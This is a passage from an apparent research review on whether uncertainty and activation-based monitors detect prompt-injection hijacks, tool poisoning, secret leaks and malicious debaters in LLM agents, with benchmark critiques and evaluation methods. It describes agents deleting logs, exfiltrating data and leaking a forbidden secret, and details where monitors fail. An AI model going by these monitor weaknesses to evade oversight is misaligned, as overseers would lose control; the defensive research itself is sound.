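| | Tool poisoning | 323 | 0.733 | 0.738 | 0.721 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No attack | 315 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.704 | 0.621 |
| | Prompt injection | 327 | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.750 | 0.642 |
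| | System override | 282 | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.645 | 0.575 |
| | Tool poisoning | 331 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.726 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No attack | 337 | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.677 | 0.695 |
| | Prompt injection | 380 | 0.763 | 0.759 | 0.718 | 0.702 |
| | System override | 309 | 0.758 | 0.744 | 0.730 | 0.431 |
| | Tool poisoning | 352 | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.673 | 0.731 |

Entropy beat the probe in all twelve rows. After correction for multiple comparisons, the differences were significant only for Qwen2.5-14B under system override, where all three uncertainty signals beat a probe that ranked worse than chance.

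These are respectable results for entropy, but they are for predicting tool errors. A step counts as an error if the agent's calls differ from the benchmark's reference list in number, order, tool or arguments. This includes both a payment to the attacker and a wrong date in a calendar entry that no attacker touched.

The AUROC for such a mixed group is a weighted average. If a share w of the errors are hijacked calls,

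AUROC = w · AUROC(hijacked calls) + (1 − w) · AUROC(ordinary errors)

where both terms use the same correct calls for comparison. Suppose that a fifth of the errors are hijacked calls and that entropy can't tell them from correct ones, but ranks ordinary errors with an AUROC of 0.9. The total is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82, about the highest value in the table. A monitor could therefore match the best result here while giving no information about hijacks.

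Entropy's AUROC under attack was between 0.017 lower and 0.027 higher than without an attack. It ranked errors about equally well in both cases, so most of what it detects may be ordinary mistakes. Bhandari and Lingthep warn against applying their results to agent safety.

Average precision for entropy ranged from 0.793 to 0.932, but we can't tell how far above chance that is without the share of errors in each condition. The probe's average precision of 0.573 at an AUROC of 0.431 suggests that more than half of the steps in that condition were errors. The comparison leaves out 311 steps where the agent should have called a tool but didn't, because they have no tool-call tokens to measure. The study has no Brier score, calibration error or lead time. As in the simulated bank, the entropy is available only after the agent has written the call.

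### A predictive entropy that isn't one

He et al. use a label much closer to compromise. They collected 108 runs in which an agent drifts from its task towards one of four goals that would serve an attacker: installing a backdoor, stealing data, keeping access to the system or deleting logs. Each run is paired with a benign run that has the same task and opening steps. Claude Opus 4.6 generated all 216 runs, which average 4.92 steps.

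For predictive entropy, one of the nine measures they tested, a separate evaluator model rates how complex each command looks, from 0 for a simple, readable command to 1 for a heavily obfuscated one. The evaluator is instructed to ignore the command's meaning and intent. Despite its name, the measure doesn't use token probabilities and doesn't come from the agent. The near-chance result mentioned earlier therefore suggests that commands in drifting runs look about as complex as legitimate ones, but it isn't evidence about the agent's uncertainty.

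He and colleagues repeated the test with three evaluators. They computed the 95% intervals by resampling whole runs, because steps in the same run are related. The last column, causal grounding, is the evaluator's rating of whether a command acts on files or targets that had already appeared in the run.

| Evaluator | "Predictive entropy" AUROC | Language-model judge AUROC | Causal grounding AUROC |
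|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.525 (0.470–0.579) | 0.697 (0.642–0.751) | 0.685 (0.630–0.739) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.565 (0.510–0.618) | 0.614 (0.560–0.666) | 0.735 (0.680–0.788) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.466 (0.412–0.521) | 0.707 (0.652–0.762) | 0.723 (0.668–0.779) |

All of these values are lower than they would be with a fairer label, because every step of a drifting run counts as positive, including the opening steps it shares with its benign partner. If a five-step run begins to drift at step 3, two of its five positive steps are harmless. By the weighted average above, even a detector that recognised every later step perfectly would have an AUROC of about 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

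The judge's AUROC also varied widely between attacks. With GPT-4o-mini, it was 0.98 for backdoors and 0.46 for attempts to keep access. The per-attack values for predictive entropy are hard to trust. Each of the four values is identical to four decimal places for all three evaluators, although the overall values differ by up to 0.10.

Half of the steps are positive, so predictive entropy's precision of 0.513 at the threshold for 80% recall is barely above the base rate. The tests of the nine measures include no AUPRC, Brier score, calibration error or lead time. But He and colleagues marked the step at which each run starts to drift, so someone could use their data to calculate how soon an alarm follows.

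### Entropy that changes partway through a prompt

Entropy gives its best results on text that a model reads. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) presents a detector for strings that an attacker's software has optimised and appended to a harmful request to make the model answer it. Such strings used to be gibberish with high perplexity, but newer methods produce fluent ones. The detector looks for the point where the model's uncertainty about the next token rises and stays high.

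It works as follows:

1. Compute the entropy at each token of the system prompt, which is the same for every request, and take the median μ as the baseline.
2. Estimate the normal spread σ from the median distance between those entropies and μ.
3. Convert the entropy Hₜ at each token of the user's message to Zₜ = (Hₜ − μ) / σ.
4. Update a running sum, Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k), starting from zero.
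5. Raise an alarm at the first token where Wₜ reaches a threshold h.

The constant k allows for small rises and is zero in the main tests. The sum never falls below zero, so a long calm stretch can't offset later rises and hide an attack. The same kind of cumulative sum detected slow reconnaissance in simulations by Tavakkoli and colleagues.

Suppose that μ is 2 nats, σ is 0.5 and h is 6, and that six tokens have these entropies:

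| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy Hₜ | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Zₜ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Running sum Wₜ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The brief rise at token 2 disappears at once, and the sustained rise from token 4 triggers the alarm at token 6. The detector estimates that the attack began at token 4, the first token after the sum was last zero.

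Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on 1,012 attack prompts and 1,012 benign ones for each of six chat models. They chose benign prompts with about the same perplexities as the fluent attacks, so perplexity over the whole prompt had AUROCs of only 0.46 to 0.51. The entropy detector reached 0.82 to 0.91, and the best detector that used perplexity in short windows reached 0.77 to 0.91. On one model, Vicuna-7B, the short-window detector did better than the entropy detector, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.82.

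Entropy itself deserves only part of the credit. With LLaMA-2-7B, the researchers applied the running sum to two signals and compared it with a detector that uses only the single highest token:

| Method | AUROC, negative log-probability | AUROC, entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum | 0.918 | 0.878 |
| Highest single token | 0.783 | 0.706 |

The running sum improved both signals, and negative log-probability was better than entropy with either method. Agent monitors may therefore benefit from accumulating weak evidence over many tokens, whichever uncertainty signal they use.

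At the threshold with the best F1, the detector with LLaMA-2-7B never raised an alarm before the attack string began. About 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. This and its F1 of 0.818 imply that it flagged roughly 84% of attacks and 22% of benign prompts. If one prompt in 100 were an attack, only about 4% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

The researchers also used the entropy detector to decide which prompts to send to Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, a use that tolerates false alarms. On a separate stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, this cut calls to the classifier by 42% without lowering its F1. But the detector still sent 58% of the stream to the classifier, so it must have flagged at least 56% of the benign prompts. It was useful as a first filter, but it flagged too many benign prompts to be used for stopping an agent.

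The positive class here is a prompt that contains an attack string, whether or not the model followed it, so the AUROC measures detection of attacks, not of compromise. The attacker types directly into the prompt, and the researchers leave attacks through text that tools return for future work. Web pages, for example, mix languages, code and tables, and entropy may shift at each boundary even without tampering. The main results don't include AUPRC, Brier score or calibration error, and lead time can't be measured without a compromise event.

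### A debate with one malicious agent

Disagreement between agents also gives strong results. Tang, Meng and colleagues (*The Value of Variance*, 2026) studied five language models that debate a question for five rounds and then vote. In the attack, one debater argues for plausible but subtly wrong conclusions. They measured how often each agent changed its answer, how often pairs of agents disagreed, and how uncertain the group was overall. The group score combines the spread of answers, any disagreement at the end, and whether removing one agent would change the vote.

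In debates on mathematics problems with one malicious debater, mean uncertainty was 2.24 to 3.53 standard deviations higher when the final answer was wrong than when it was right, depending on the uncertainty measure. Tang and colleagues give no AUROC, but these differences would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.94 to 0.99 if the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal variance. This is only a rough guide, because scores confined to the range from 0 to 1 can't be exactly normal. The correlations between uncertainty and accuracy were also slightly stronger under attack (−0.77 to −0.89) than without an attack (−0.68 to −0.82).

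This attacker wants a wrong answer, but many wrong answers have nothing to do with the attack. With Qwen agents, about 30% of debates on these problems ended in a wrong answer without an attack, compared with about 65% when one debater was malicious. Up to nearly half of the failures under attack might therefore have happened anyway, because the problems were hard. The large separation may come partly from these hard problems.

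The scores also cover the whole debate, including the final vote, so they can't provide a warning before it ends. A threshold set on normal debates might not work under attack. In a mixed group of models, one malicious debater raised the average group uncertainty on the mathematics problems from 0.285 to 0.522. A malicious agent that convinced everyone in the first round would instead lower group uncertainty, because the group would then agree on a wrong answer. Tang and colleagues report none of the five measures for these signals.

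### When leaks cluster in early rounds

A signal can look predictive only because compromise tends to happen at certain times. Raghav (2026) encountered this problem in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, which studies agents that give in to pressure from a teammate. A target agent holds a secret, such as a token for deploying software, that its operator has told it never to share. Another agent openly asks for the secret for up to 20 rounds. In some runs the target refuses throughout, and in others it refuses at first and then gives in. The task is to identify the model call that leaks the secret before the model writes it.

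Leaks tended to come in early rounds. A monitor that knew only the round number, and rated early rounds as riskier, would therefore seem to predict them. An invented example with two rounds shows how:

| Round | Calls that leak | Other calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 |

Such a monitor gives every call in round 1 a high score and every call in round 10 a low one. Pairing each of the 5 leaking calls with each of the 15 non-leaking calls gives 75 pairs. The four leaking calls in round 1 score higher than the nine non-leaking calls in round 10, which makes 36 correctly ordered pairs. Another 33 pairs are tied because both calls come from the same round. In the remaining 6, the leaking call in round 10 scores lower than a non-leaking call in round 1. AUROC is therefore (36 + 33/2) / 75 = 0.70, even though the scores don't depend on anything the agent did.

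Raghav removes this effect by comparing each call only with others from the same scenario and the same round. For each such group g, AUROC is computed as usual, and the result is an average weighted by the number of leaking calls n_g in the group:

AUROC = Σ_g (n_g / Σ n_g) · AUROC_g

In the example, all scores within a round are tied, so the monitor gets 0.5 in both rounds and overall. Suppose a better monitor reads the agent's messages and ranks 18 of the 24 pairs correctly in round 1 and 6 of the 9 pairs in round 10. Its values are 0.75 and 0.667, and its weighted average is (4 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.667) / 5 = 0.733. The round number contributes nothing to this figure because every comparison is made within a single round.

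Grouping by scenario works the same way. If agents leak a deployment token more readily than a reserve price, a monitor that merely identified the scenario would have a higher pooled AUROC, but no advantage within a scenario. Raghav also scores only the calls made after the target has read the secret, up to and including the first leak. Including earlier calls could let a monitor do well by detecting the read, and after the first leak the secret is already in the conversation.

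An operator knows the round number and may sensibly use it. The within-round AUROC measures only whether the signal adds information beyond the round number. Its drawback is that it excludes any group containing only leaking calls or only other calls, because such a group has no pairs to compare.

Run length could confound the entropy results. Hijacked runs in the simulated bank took more turns to finish. If entropy rises as any conversation gets longer, pooling all steps would give hijacked runs a higher average even if the hijack had no direct effect on entropy. Zhu and colleagues plot entropy by turn, which avoids most of this problem, but only the longer runs reach the late turns where the difference appears.

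Length could similarly affect detection within a prompt. With k set to zero, the running sum used by Alshaalan and Rodrigues tends to reach higher values in longer messages, even when entropy only fluctuates around the baseline. Their attack strings make messages longer and always come at the end, where the sum has had the most time to grow. They matched benign prompts to attacks on perplexity, and matching on length as well would show how much length affects the results.

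### Probes and text monitors

Raghav's study contains no uncertainty signal, but its label, a call that leaks the secret, is a clear case of compromise. It therefore gives an idea of how well other signals can do. The main detector is a probe that reads the model's activations at the last token of its input. The test episodes used the same six scenarios as the development data, and the within-round AUROCs were:

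| Detector | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Probe before the model writes anything | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Probe on the model's private reasoning | – | 0.91 |
| Text classifier trained on the same calls | 0.96 | – |
| Text monitor without training on these calls | 0.75 | – |

With Qwen3-32B, 38 of the 1,825 scored test calls leaked the secret, a base rate of 2.1%. At a threshold set to flag 5% of calls in control episodes, where nobody asks for the secret, the probe caught 82% of the leaks. The untrained monitor caught 26% while flagging control calls at a similar rate.

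With Qwen3-32B, the text classifier performed almost as well as the probe, although it only counts words in the latest message the agent received. Most of the probe's advantage over the untrained monitor therefore comes from training on labelled calls, not from access to activations. An uncertainty signal with a single threshold gets no such training, so a fair comparison would give it the same labelled data, for instance by training a classifier on several uncertainty measures.

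The warning also comes very late. The probe is good at detecting the call that leaks, only modestly accurate at predicting a leak in this round or the next, and weak at predicting whether an episode will ever contain one. Its lead time is zero steps, though the alarm still comes before the model writes the secret.

False alarms also add up over an episode. Test episodes with a persistent teammate had about 20 scored calls each. If each call in a harmless episode of that length had an independent 5% chance of an alarm, 64% of such episodes would contain at least one. Raghav likewise finds that halting on any alarm would stop most benign episodes. Even if refusals set off the probe no more often than control calls do, only about one alarm in four would be real. The probe also flags disclosures that the operator permits, so it seems to respond more to whether the agent is about to share information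 than to whether it is about to break a rule. The study mainly reports AUROC and the share of leaks caught, rather than AUPRC, Brier score or calibration error.

Zhu and colleagues also trained probes, and the results look even better. With activations from the point where the agent reads the tool's output, AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 1.000 across the nine models and AUPRC from 0.934 to 1.000. At a 5% false-alarm rate, these probes caught 86% to 100% of hijacked runs, and the alarm would come before the agent acts.

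The lack of runs in which the agent resisted the attack weakens this result too. For the three models that gave in to every attack, the probe could succeed just by recognising hostile text. The probe also performed worse at the later point where the agent commits to a tool call. For Qwen3-14B, the share of hijacked runs caught at a 5% false-alarm rate dropped from 97% to 53%. A probe that tracked the decision to obey the attacker should do at least as well at that point, so the drop suggests that it mostly detects exposure to hostile text. The experiment also used only 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals, so the test runs probably resembled the training runs closely.

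Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, likewise detect whether an attack is attempted, not whether it succeeds. Their detector uses the model's activations, before it answers, to classify prompts as benign or as attempts to extract passwords or keys. On Qwen-7B it had an AUROC of 0.998 and a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, while four detectors based on the model's answer had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.90.

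If the labels are based on the prompts rather than the model's answers, the comparison puts the text detectors at a disadvantage. When the model refuses an attacker's request, its answer contains no secret, so a text detector that raises no alarm is correct about compromise but is scored as missing a positive case. The activation detector also benefited from a controlled set-up in which the researchers knew where the credentials were. The main table reports AUROC, F1 and the false-alarm rate, but not AUPRC, Brier score, calibration error or lead time.

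These near-perfect probes all learned from labelled attacks or leaks. The probe of Bhandari and Lingthep learned only from runs without an attack and did worse than plain entropy, so activations do not always beat uncertainty. The training data may not be the only reason for the difference, because their target was tool errors. Results also depend on how a detector uses its evidence. In tests by He and colleagues, a language model rated each step for departures from the agent's role, goal and evidence, and the highest rating in each run had an AUROC of 0.974 to 0.989. This is higher than the step-level values in their earlier tests, partly because the harmless opening steps no longer count as positives when whole runs are scored.

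### Reading the evidence by signal and label

Five of the seven studies test something that they call uncertainty or entropy:

| Study | What the signal measures | Positive class | Base rate | AUROC | Missing measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Entropy of the agent's own tokens | Hijacked run | Not given for the entropy comparison | Not reported | All five |
| Bhandari and Lingthep | Entropy of the agent's tool call | Wrong tool call | Not given by condition | 0.711–0.819 | Lead time, Brier score, ECE |
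| He and colleagues | Another model's rating of how complex a command looks | Any step of a drifting run | 50% | 0.466–0.565 | Lead time, AUPRC, Brier score, ECE |
| Alshaalan and Rodrigues | Entropy over the user's message | Prompt with an attack string | 50% | 0.82–0.91 | Lead time, AUPRC, Brier score, ECE |
| Tang and colleagues | Changed answers and disagreement in a debate | Wrong final answer | About 65% (mathematics, Qwen agents) | Not reported | All five |

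The studies report AUROCs from below chance to 0.91, but they hardly contradict each other because they measure different things. Entropy over incoming text responds to text that is unusual for the model. Entropy over an agent's own tool calls ranks mistakes moderately well, with or without an attacker. The only direct evidence about compromise is that hijacked agents in the simulated bank had higher entropy, which may just reflect exposure to the attack. Whether uncertainty predicts compromise is therefore still largely untested.

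None of the five studies includes a Brier score or calibration error, so there is no evidence that these signals could be turned into usable probabilities of compromise. Three of the studies also have base rates of 50% or more, far above what an operator would see. Every study used a fixed set of attacks, so the results put no bound on how a monitor would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

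Entropy over incoming text is the most promising signal for early detection. A detector that tracks it could raise an alarm while the agent is still reading, before it acts. However, the detector would be identifying the injection rather than compromise. In most hijacks, an agent's uncertainty about its own tool call appears too late to give any lead time.

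## What a dataset and a report must contain

Testing whether uncertainty predicts compromise requires runs labeled with the step where the attack entered and the step where it succeeded. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides such labels for every step of 12,536 runs. The September 2026 benchmark contains no uncertainty signal, but it is detailed enough to plan a full evaluation around, and evaluators can learn from its flaws.

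### Runs that no agent carried out

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote each run in a single call, including the agent's thoughts, the tool calls, the tools' replies and the labels. No tool ever ran. Each run combines one of 250 tasks with a "world", which is an invented user with an employer and a list of contacts. The tasks cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. Instructions told the model which kind of run to write:

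| Kind of run | Runs | Step labels in order |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 4,000 | Benign throughout |
| Hard negative | 1,500 | Benign throughout, though some text looks suspicious |
| Resisted attack | 1,500 | Benign, failed injection, benign |
| Full hijack | 3,136 | Benign, injection point, hijacked to the end |
| Partial hijack | 1,500 | Benign, injection point, one or two hijacked steps, benign |
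| Delayed execution | 900 | Benign, injection point, benign, one hijacked step, benign |

A program rejected 3,364 of 15,900 candidate runs, mostly for using tools that didn't belong to the domain. A manual check of 1,200 accepted runs found that 99.6% were labeled correctly. The same language model also reviewed the runs and did much worse, rejecting 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, typically because their harmless text looked like an attack.

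The injection is the step labelled "injection point" or "failed injection", and the compromise is the first hijacked step. With these labels, an evaluator can separate clean, resisted and compromised runs.

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trained a detector on these labels. A fixed language encoder turns the text of each step into a list of numbers. Four more numbers record whether the action involves email addresses or web addresses outside the user's known contacts. A small Transformer, the type of network that language models use, then processes all the steps together. It outputs the probability that the run was compromised and assigns each step one of the four labels.

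On 1,722 test runs, DriftNet detected 763 of 775 compromised runs and raised 14 false alarms on 947 safe ones. It identified the exact injection step in 98.7% of the compromised runs. To score the hijacked span, Pinjari and Saint-Germain divided the number of steps shared by the predicted and true spans by the number in at least one of them, which gave a mean of 0.979. DriftNet flagged none of the 218 resisted attacks.

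That last result may be easier to achieve than it looks. The thought in which the agent refuses averages 54 words, while the average thought in the benchmark has 79 characters, so length alone could reveal a resisted attack. DriftNet also processes finished runs, so its label for step 3 can depend on what happened at step 6. Such labels are useful for cleaning up after an attack, but they don't measure lead time.

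### What the labels can and can't support

AUROC, AUPRC, the Brier score and ECE need only a forecast and an outcome for each run, so an evaluator could compute all four on AgentDrift. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report only an AUROC of 0.734 and an AUPRC of 0.754, at a base rate of 44%, for a logistic regression on simple features such as suspicious keywords and outside recipients. They report none of the four metrics, and no lead time, for DriftNet. DriftNet's 26 errors alone mean its Brier score is at least 0.0135, compared with 0.248 for a constant forecast of the base rate.

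Lead time in steps can also be measured, but it can't vary much. In the full and partial hijacks, which make up 84% of the compromised runs, the first hijacked step comes directly after the injection. A monitor that raises the alarm as soon as the agent reads the hostile text therefore has a lead of one step. Only the 900 delayed executions allow a longer lead.

The position of the injection also predicts the outcome. Hostile text arrives at step 2 in 1,493 of the 1,500 resisted attacks, but at step 3 or 4 in 2,976 of the 5,536 successful ones. A monitor that recognised hostile text and otherwise used only the step number could rank successful attacks above resisted ones with an AUROC of 0.77. Comparing runs at the same step, as Raghav did for leaks, would remove this advantage.

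Three things needed to test uncertainty as an early warning are missing. The first is clock time. The records have no timestamps, and no tool ran, so there were no durations to record.

Token probabilities are missing too. Computing them afterward by running the text through an open model wouldn't measure an agent's uncertainty. Llama wrote the hijacks because its instructions asked for them, so its probabilities would reflect how well the text fits those instructions. A different model's probabilities would reflect how predictable the actions are to that model, not how uncertain the agent was when it chose them. A suitable dataset needs token probabilities recorded from live agents at every step.

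The benchmark's base rate is also unrealistic, since 44% of its runs end in compromise. An evaluator can correct for this afterwards, but the correction relies on an assumption that often fails.

### An evaluation in order

The evaluator first splits the data by task. AgentDrift has about 50 runs per task, and its original split puts nearly every task in all three of the training, validation and test sets. A detector trained on many runs of a task can learn the normal steps and detect any departure from them, an advantage it won't have on a new task. DriftNet uses a second split that puts each task in only one set, with 9,081 runs for training, 1,733 for validation and 1,722 for testing.

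A detector can still recognise the invented users when the data is split by task. In four of the five domains, the programs that generated different kinds of run used different pools of worlds. A lookup table that finds a test run's world in the training data and predicts that world's most common kind of run is right about compromise 86.9% of the time on the task-separated split, compared with 55.0% for always answering "safe". DriftNet reads names and addresses in the text, so part of its accuracy may come from recognising them.

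Separating both tasks and worlds uses up data quickly. If an evaluator holds out a fifth of each, only about 4% of runs, or about 500, combine a new task with a new world. About 32% combine a new task with an old world or an old task with a new world, and the evaluator has to drop them. The evaluator can keep more data by splitting only by task and replacing names and addresses with placeholders such as "contact" and "outside address", one of two remedies that Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend.

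The split should also hold out whole types of attack, so that memorising attack text doesn't improve the score. AgentDrift tags each attack with one of six goals, but these tags are of little use for choosing what to hold out. For every goal, including those unrelated to theft, a hijacked step sends something to an outside address in 47% to 57% of runs, and 28.9% of all the hostile texts name the same fictitious domain. Holding out a pattern such as delayed execution, with the domain masked, would be a harder test.

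In their study of system records, King and colleagues hold out entire attack families, along with the benign sessions from the same hosts, so a detector can't succeed by recognising a host. This test may still be too easy, since one of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.874 on unseen attack families but 0.662 on five known families when a different agent produced the sessions. The detector relied on the number of temporary files, which the first agent's software always creates.

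Next, the evaluator fits the signal on the training runs and uses development runs to make choices such as the uncertainty measure, its direction and how to combine tokens. Making these choices on the test runs would favour whichever option happened to suit those runs. For DriftNet, Pinjari and Saint-Germain selected the best of 20 configurations on the validation runs. That configuration made 10 errors on the validation runs and 26 on a nearly equal number of test runs. The test tasks may have been harder, but selecting the best configuration also inflates its validation result.

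Every input must come from the part of the run that a live monitor would have seen when making the prediction. AgentDrift's logistic regression uses the total number of steps, which isn't known until the run ends. Lin and colleagues measured how much this kind of leak can improve predictions of task success. A baseline that used only the number of elapsed steps had an AUROC of 0.562, and adding the final run length raised it to 0.645.

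Recalibration needs runs that the model was not trained on. DriftNet finished training with a loss of 0.007 on the training runs but around 0.1 on the validation runs, so a curve fitted to the training scores would treat the forecasts as almost perfect. Training also gives each compromised run a weight of 1.27 to balance the two classes, so DriftNet's raw outputs suit a base rate of about 50%. Recalibrating on unweighted runs also corrects this.

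The evaluator then sets the threshold so that the share of safe runs with an alarm stays within a budget. Each safe run counts once, using its highest forecast across all steps. If the evaluator chooses the threshold on the test runs, the reported false-alarm rate will meet the budget even if the rate on new runs does not. A small calibration set gives an imprecise threshold. With 500 safe runs and a budget of 1%, five runs exceed the threshold, and the true rate on similar new runs could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%. The runs used for Platt scaling can also be used to set the threshold, because a curve that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change which runs rank highest.

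Finally, the evaluator scores the test runs once. Scoring them repeatedly can lead to keeping a change that helped only by luck. DriftNet scored its test runs once, with its threshold fixed at the default of 0.5.

### How many independent cases there are

Five forecasts from one run share an outcome, so they don't count as five independent tests. Runs of the same task are also related, since a monitor that misreads one of them will probably misread others. The usual remedy is a bootstrap over whole tasks:

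1. Draw as many tasks as the test set contains, with replacement.
2. Take every run and every step of each task drawn, as often as the task was drawn.
3. Recompute all five measures.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of each measure.

If each task has m runs and the monitor's errors on two runs of the same task have a correlation of ρ, then n runs carry about as much information about the error rate as

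n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. DriftNet's 1,722 test runs come from roughly 34 tasks with about 50 runs each. With a correlation of only 0.1, they would be worth about 290 independent runs.

If the recalibration curve is also uncertain, the evaluator should refit it in every resample. In one of Lin and colleagues' tests on task success, refitting widened the 95% interval for the calibration error of recalibrated confidence from 0.018–0.076 to 0.017–0.133.

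Agents also behave differently from one attempt to the next. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends running each task several times and reporting the variance, worst case and frequency of serious security failures, as well as the mean. Repeating a task shows how much chance affects the result, but it doesn't replace testing on more tasks.

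Performance estimates are imprecise when there are few compromised runs, even if there are many safe ones. King and colleagues' detectors had similar average AUROCs for two types of attack when using application records, 0.608 and 0.586. The standard error was 0.109 for the first type, which had 11 positive sessions, and 0.045 for the second, which had 244.

AUPRC is especially sensitive to ranking mistakes when few runs are compromised. Suppose a test has 1,000 runs, ten of them compromised. A monitor that ranks those ten at the top has an average precision of 1. If it ranks one safe run above them, average precision falls to 0.80, while AUROC falls to 0.999. With 100 compromised runs, the same mistake would lower average precision to 0.96.

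ECE gives little weight to the highest forecasts when few runs receive them. The ten runs with the highest forecasts make up 1% of the data, so even a gap of 0.5 between forecast and frequency there adds only 0.005 to the ECE. The gap is also hard to estimate from ten runs. If half of all such runs end in compromise, the observed share in a group of ten will differ from 50% by at least 10 percentage points about three quarters of the time. An evaluator should therefore also report how many of the runs with an alarm were compromised and how many compromises the forecasts predicted among them.

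### From 40% compromised to 1%

When safe runs became ten times as common in the ten-run example, we corrected the forecasts by multiplying their odds by 0.1. In general, if the base rate changes from π to π′, a forecast p becomes p′, where

p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

A forecast of 0.80 has odds of 4. The odds of compromise are 2/3 at a base rate of 40% and 1/99 at a base rate of 1%, so the formula multiplies the forecast's odds by (1/99)/(2/3), or 0.0152. The new odds are 0.0606, a probability of 0.057.

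As before, the correction assumes that only the base rate differs and that compromised and safe runs otherwise look the same. For safe runs, this can fail even if only the attack rate changes, because when attacks are rarer, fewer safe runs include an attack that the agent resisted.

Suppose a monitor flags 80% of compromised runs, 50% of resisted attacks and 1% of clean runs. The test data contain 40% compromised, 20% resisted and 40% clean runs, so the false-alarm rate, measured over all safe runs (resisted and clean), is 17.3%. If attacks then become 40 times rarer but succeed as often, 1% of runs are compromised and 0.5% are resisted. Nearly all safe runs are now clean, so the false-alarm rate falls to about 1.2%, and 39% of alarms are real. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 17.3%, only 4.5% of alarms would be real.

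To avoid this error, the monitor can forecast separate probabilities for clean, resisted and compromised runs. The evaluator multiplies each probability by the ratio of that run type's new share to its old share, then divides the products by their sum so that they add up to one. This requires a dataset that labels resisted attacks separately, as AgentDrift does.

Rescaling also magnifies small errors in forecasts close to 1. Twelve of DriftNet's 14 false alarms had forecasts above 0.99, so at most 98.5% of the test runs above that level were compromised. At a base rate of 1%, that share would fall to 44% or less, but a forecast of 0.9999 would still be 0.99 after rescaling. The forecasts therefore need to be recalibrated before rescaling, with enough runs near the top of the scale to detect an error of one or two percentage points.

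Rescaling cannot correct for attacks that look different from those in the test data. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that security benchmarks become outdated as attackers and defences change, and they propose adding new tasks regularly while keeping some old ones for comparison.

### When an alarm ends the run

When a monitor stops a run, the logs can't show whether that run would have ended in compromise, which is needed to evaluate the monitor. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs would end in compromise, and the monitor stops 80 of those and 45 of the 900 safe runs. The logs then contain 875 finished runs, of which 20, or 2.3%, were compromised, although the true base rate was 10%.

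Because the stopped runs have no outcomes, none of the 80 successful warnings has a compromise step, and their lead times are unknown. The runs with the highest forecasts also lack outcomes, so nobody can check their calibration. Precision depends entirely on what the evaluator assumes about the stopped runs. It would be 0% if they counted every stopped run as safe and 100% if they counted every one as compromised, while the true value is 64%. If the next monitor were trained on the finished runs, its examples of attacks would mostly be ones the current monitor missed.

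Lin and colleagues recommend switching off the control policy during evaluation or correcting for the selection it causes. In a study of agent compromise, switching it off would mean that the monitor only records its alarms while the agent continues in a sandbox. Every run would then have an outcome unless it reached a step limit.

Once the monitor is in use, an operator could let a random tenth of the stopped runs continue in a sandbox copy of the real environment and count each continued run ten times. In the example, this would provide outcomes for only 12 or 13 of the 125 stopped runs, so estimates would be rough. The copy must match the original closely, because an agent may behave differently if its tools return implausible results.

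Pausing the agent and asking it to reconsider causes a similar problem, even if the run then continues, because the later steps no longer show what the agent would have done without the warning.

### A complete results table

Above its results, an evaluation should list the signal, the predicted event, the data splits, and the number of tasks and attack types in the test. The ten invented runs provide the numbers for an example table, which uses the forecasts after step 5 and an alarm threshold of 0.6.

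| Result | Value | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised runs | 4 of 10 | – |
| AUROC | 0.792 | 0.5 for a random ranking |
| AUPRC, as average precision | 0.747 | 0.529 for a random ranking of these ten runs |
| Brier score | 0.180 | 0.240 for a constant forecast of 0.4 |
| ECE, five equal-width bins | 0.210 | 0.227 on average for perfectly calibrated forecasts |
| Missed compromises | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 with no monitor |
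| Safe runs with a false alarm | 1 of 6 | The budget fixed in advance |
| Compromises flagged at least 1 step ahead | 3 of 4 | 1 in 6 for random alarms |
| Compromises flagged at least 2 steps ahead | 2 of 4 | 1 in 6 for random alarms |
| Mean lead, misses counted as zero | 2.25 steps | 1.08 steps for random alarms |
| Precision if 1% of runs are compromised | 4.3% | 1% for random alarms |

The random alarms go off in one run out of six, which matches the monitor's false-alarm rate. They go off at step 1, which gives the longest possible leads. A real table would also give a 95% interval for each value. With ten runs, the interval for the share of missed compromises would run from about 1% to 81%, even if the runs were all independent.

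A report should give the false alarm rate separately for each kind of safe run. AgentDrift's logistic regression flagged 12.5% of safe runs overall, but the rate was 10.5% for benign runs, 11.6% for hard negatives and 18.7% for resisted attacks.

The protocol of Lin and colleagues has much in common with this table, although it is for predicting task success. It requires a calibration error, a proper score such as the Brier score and a ranking measure, with intervals from resampling whole runs. Their list of common metrics includes neither AUPRC nor detection lead time. Task success is determined at the end of the run, so any forecast made before then can be checked against it. A compromise can occur at any step, so the evaluator has to exclude forecasts made after the attacker has succeeded and record how far ahead of the compromise the alarm came.

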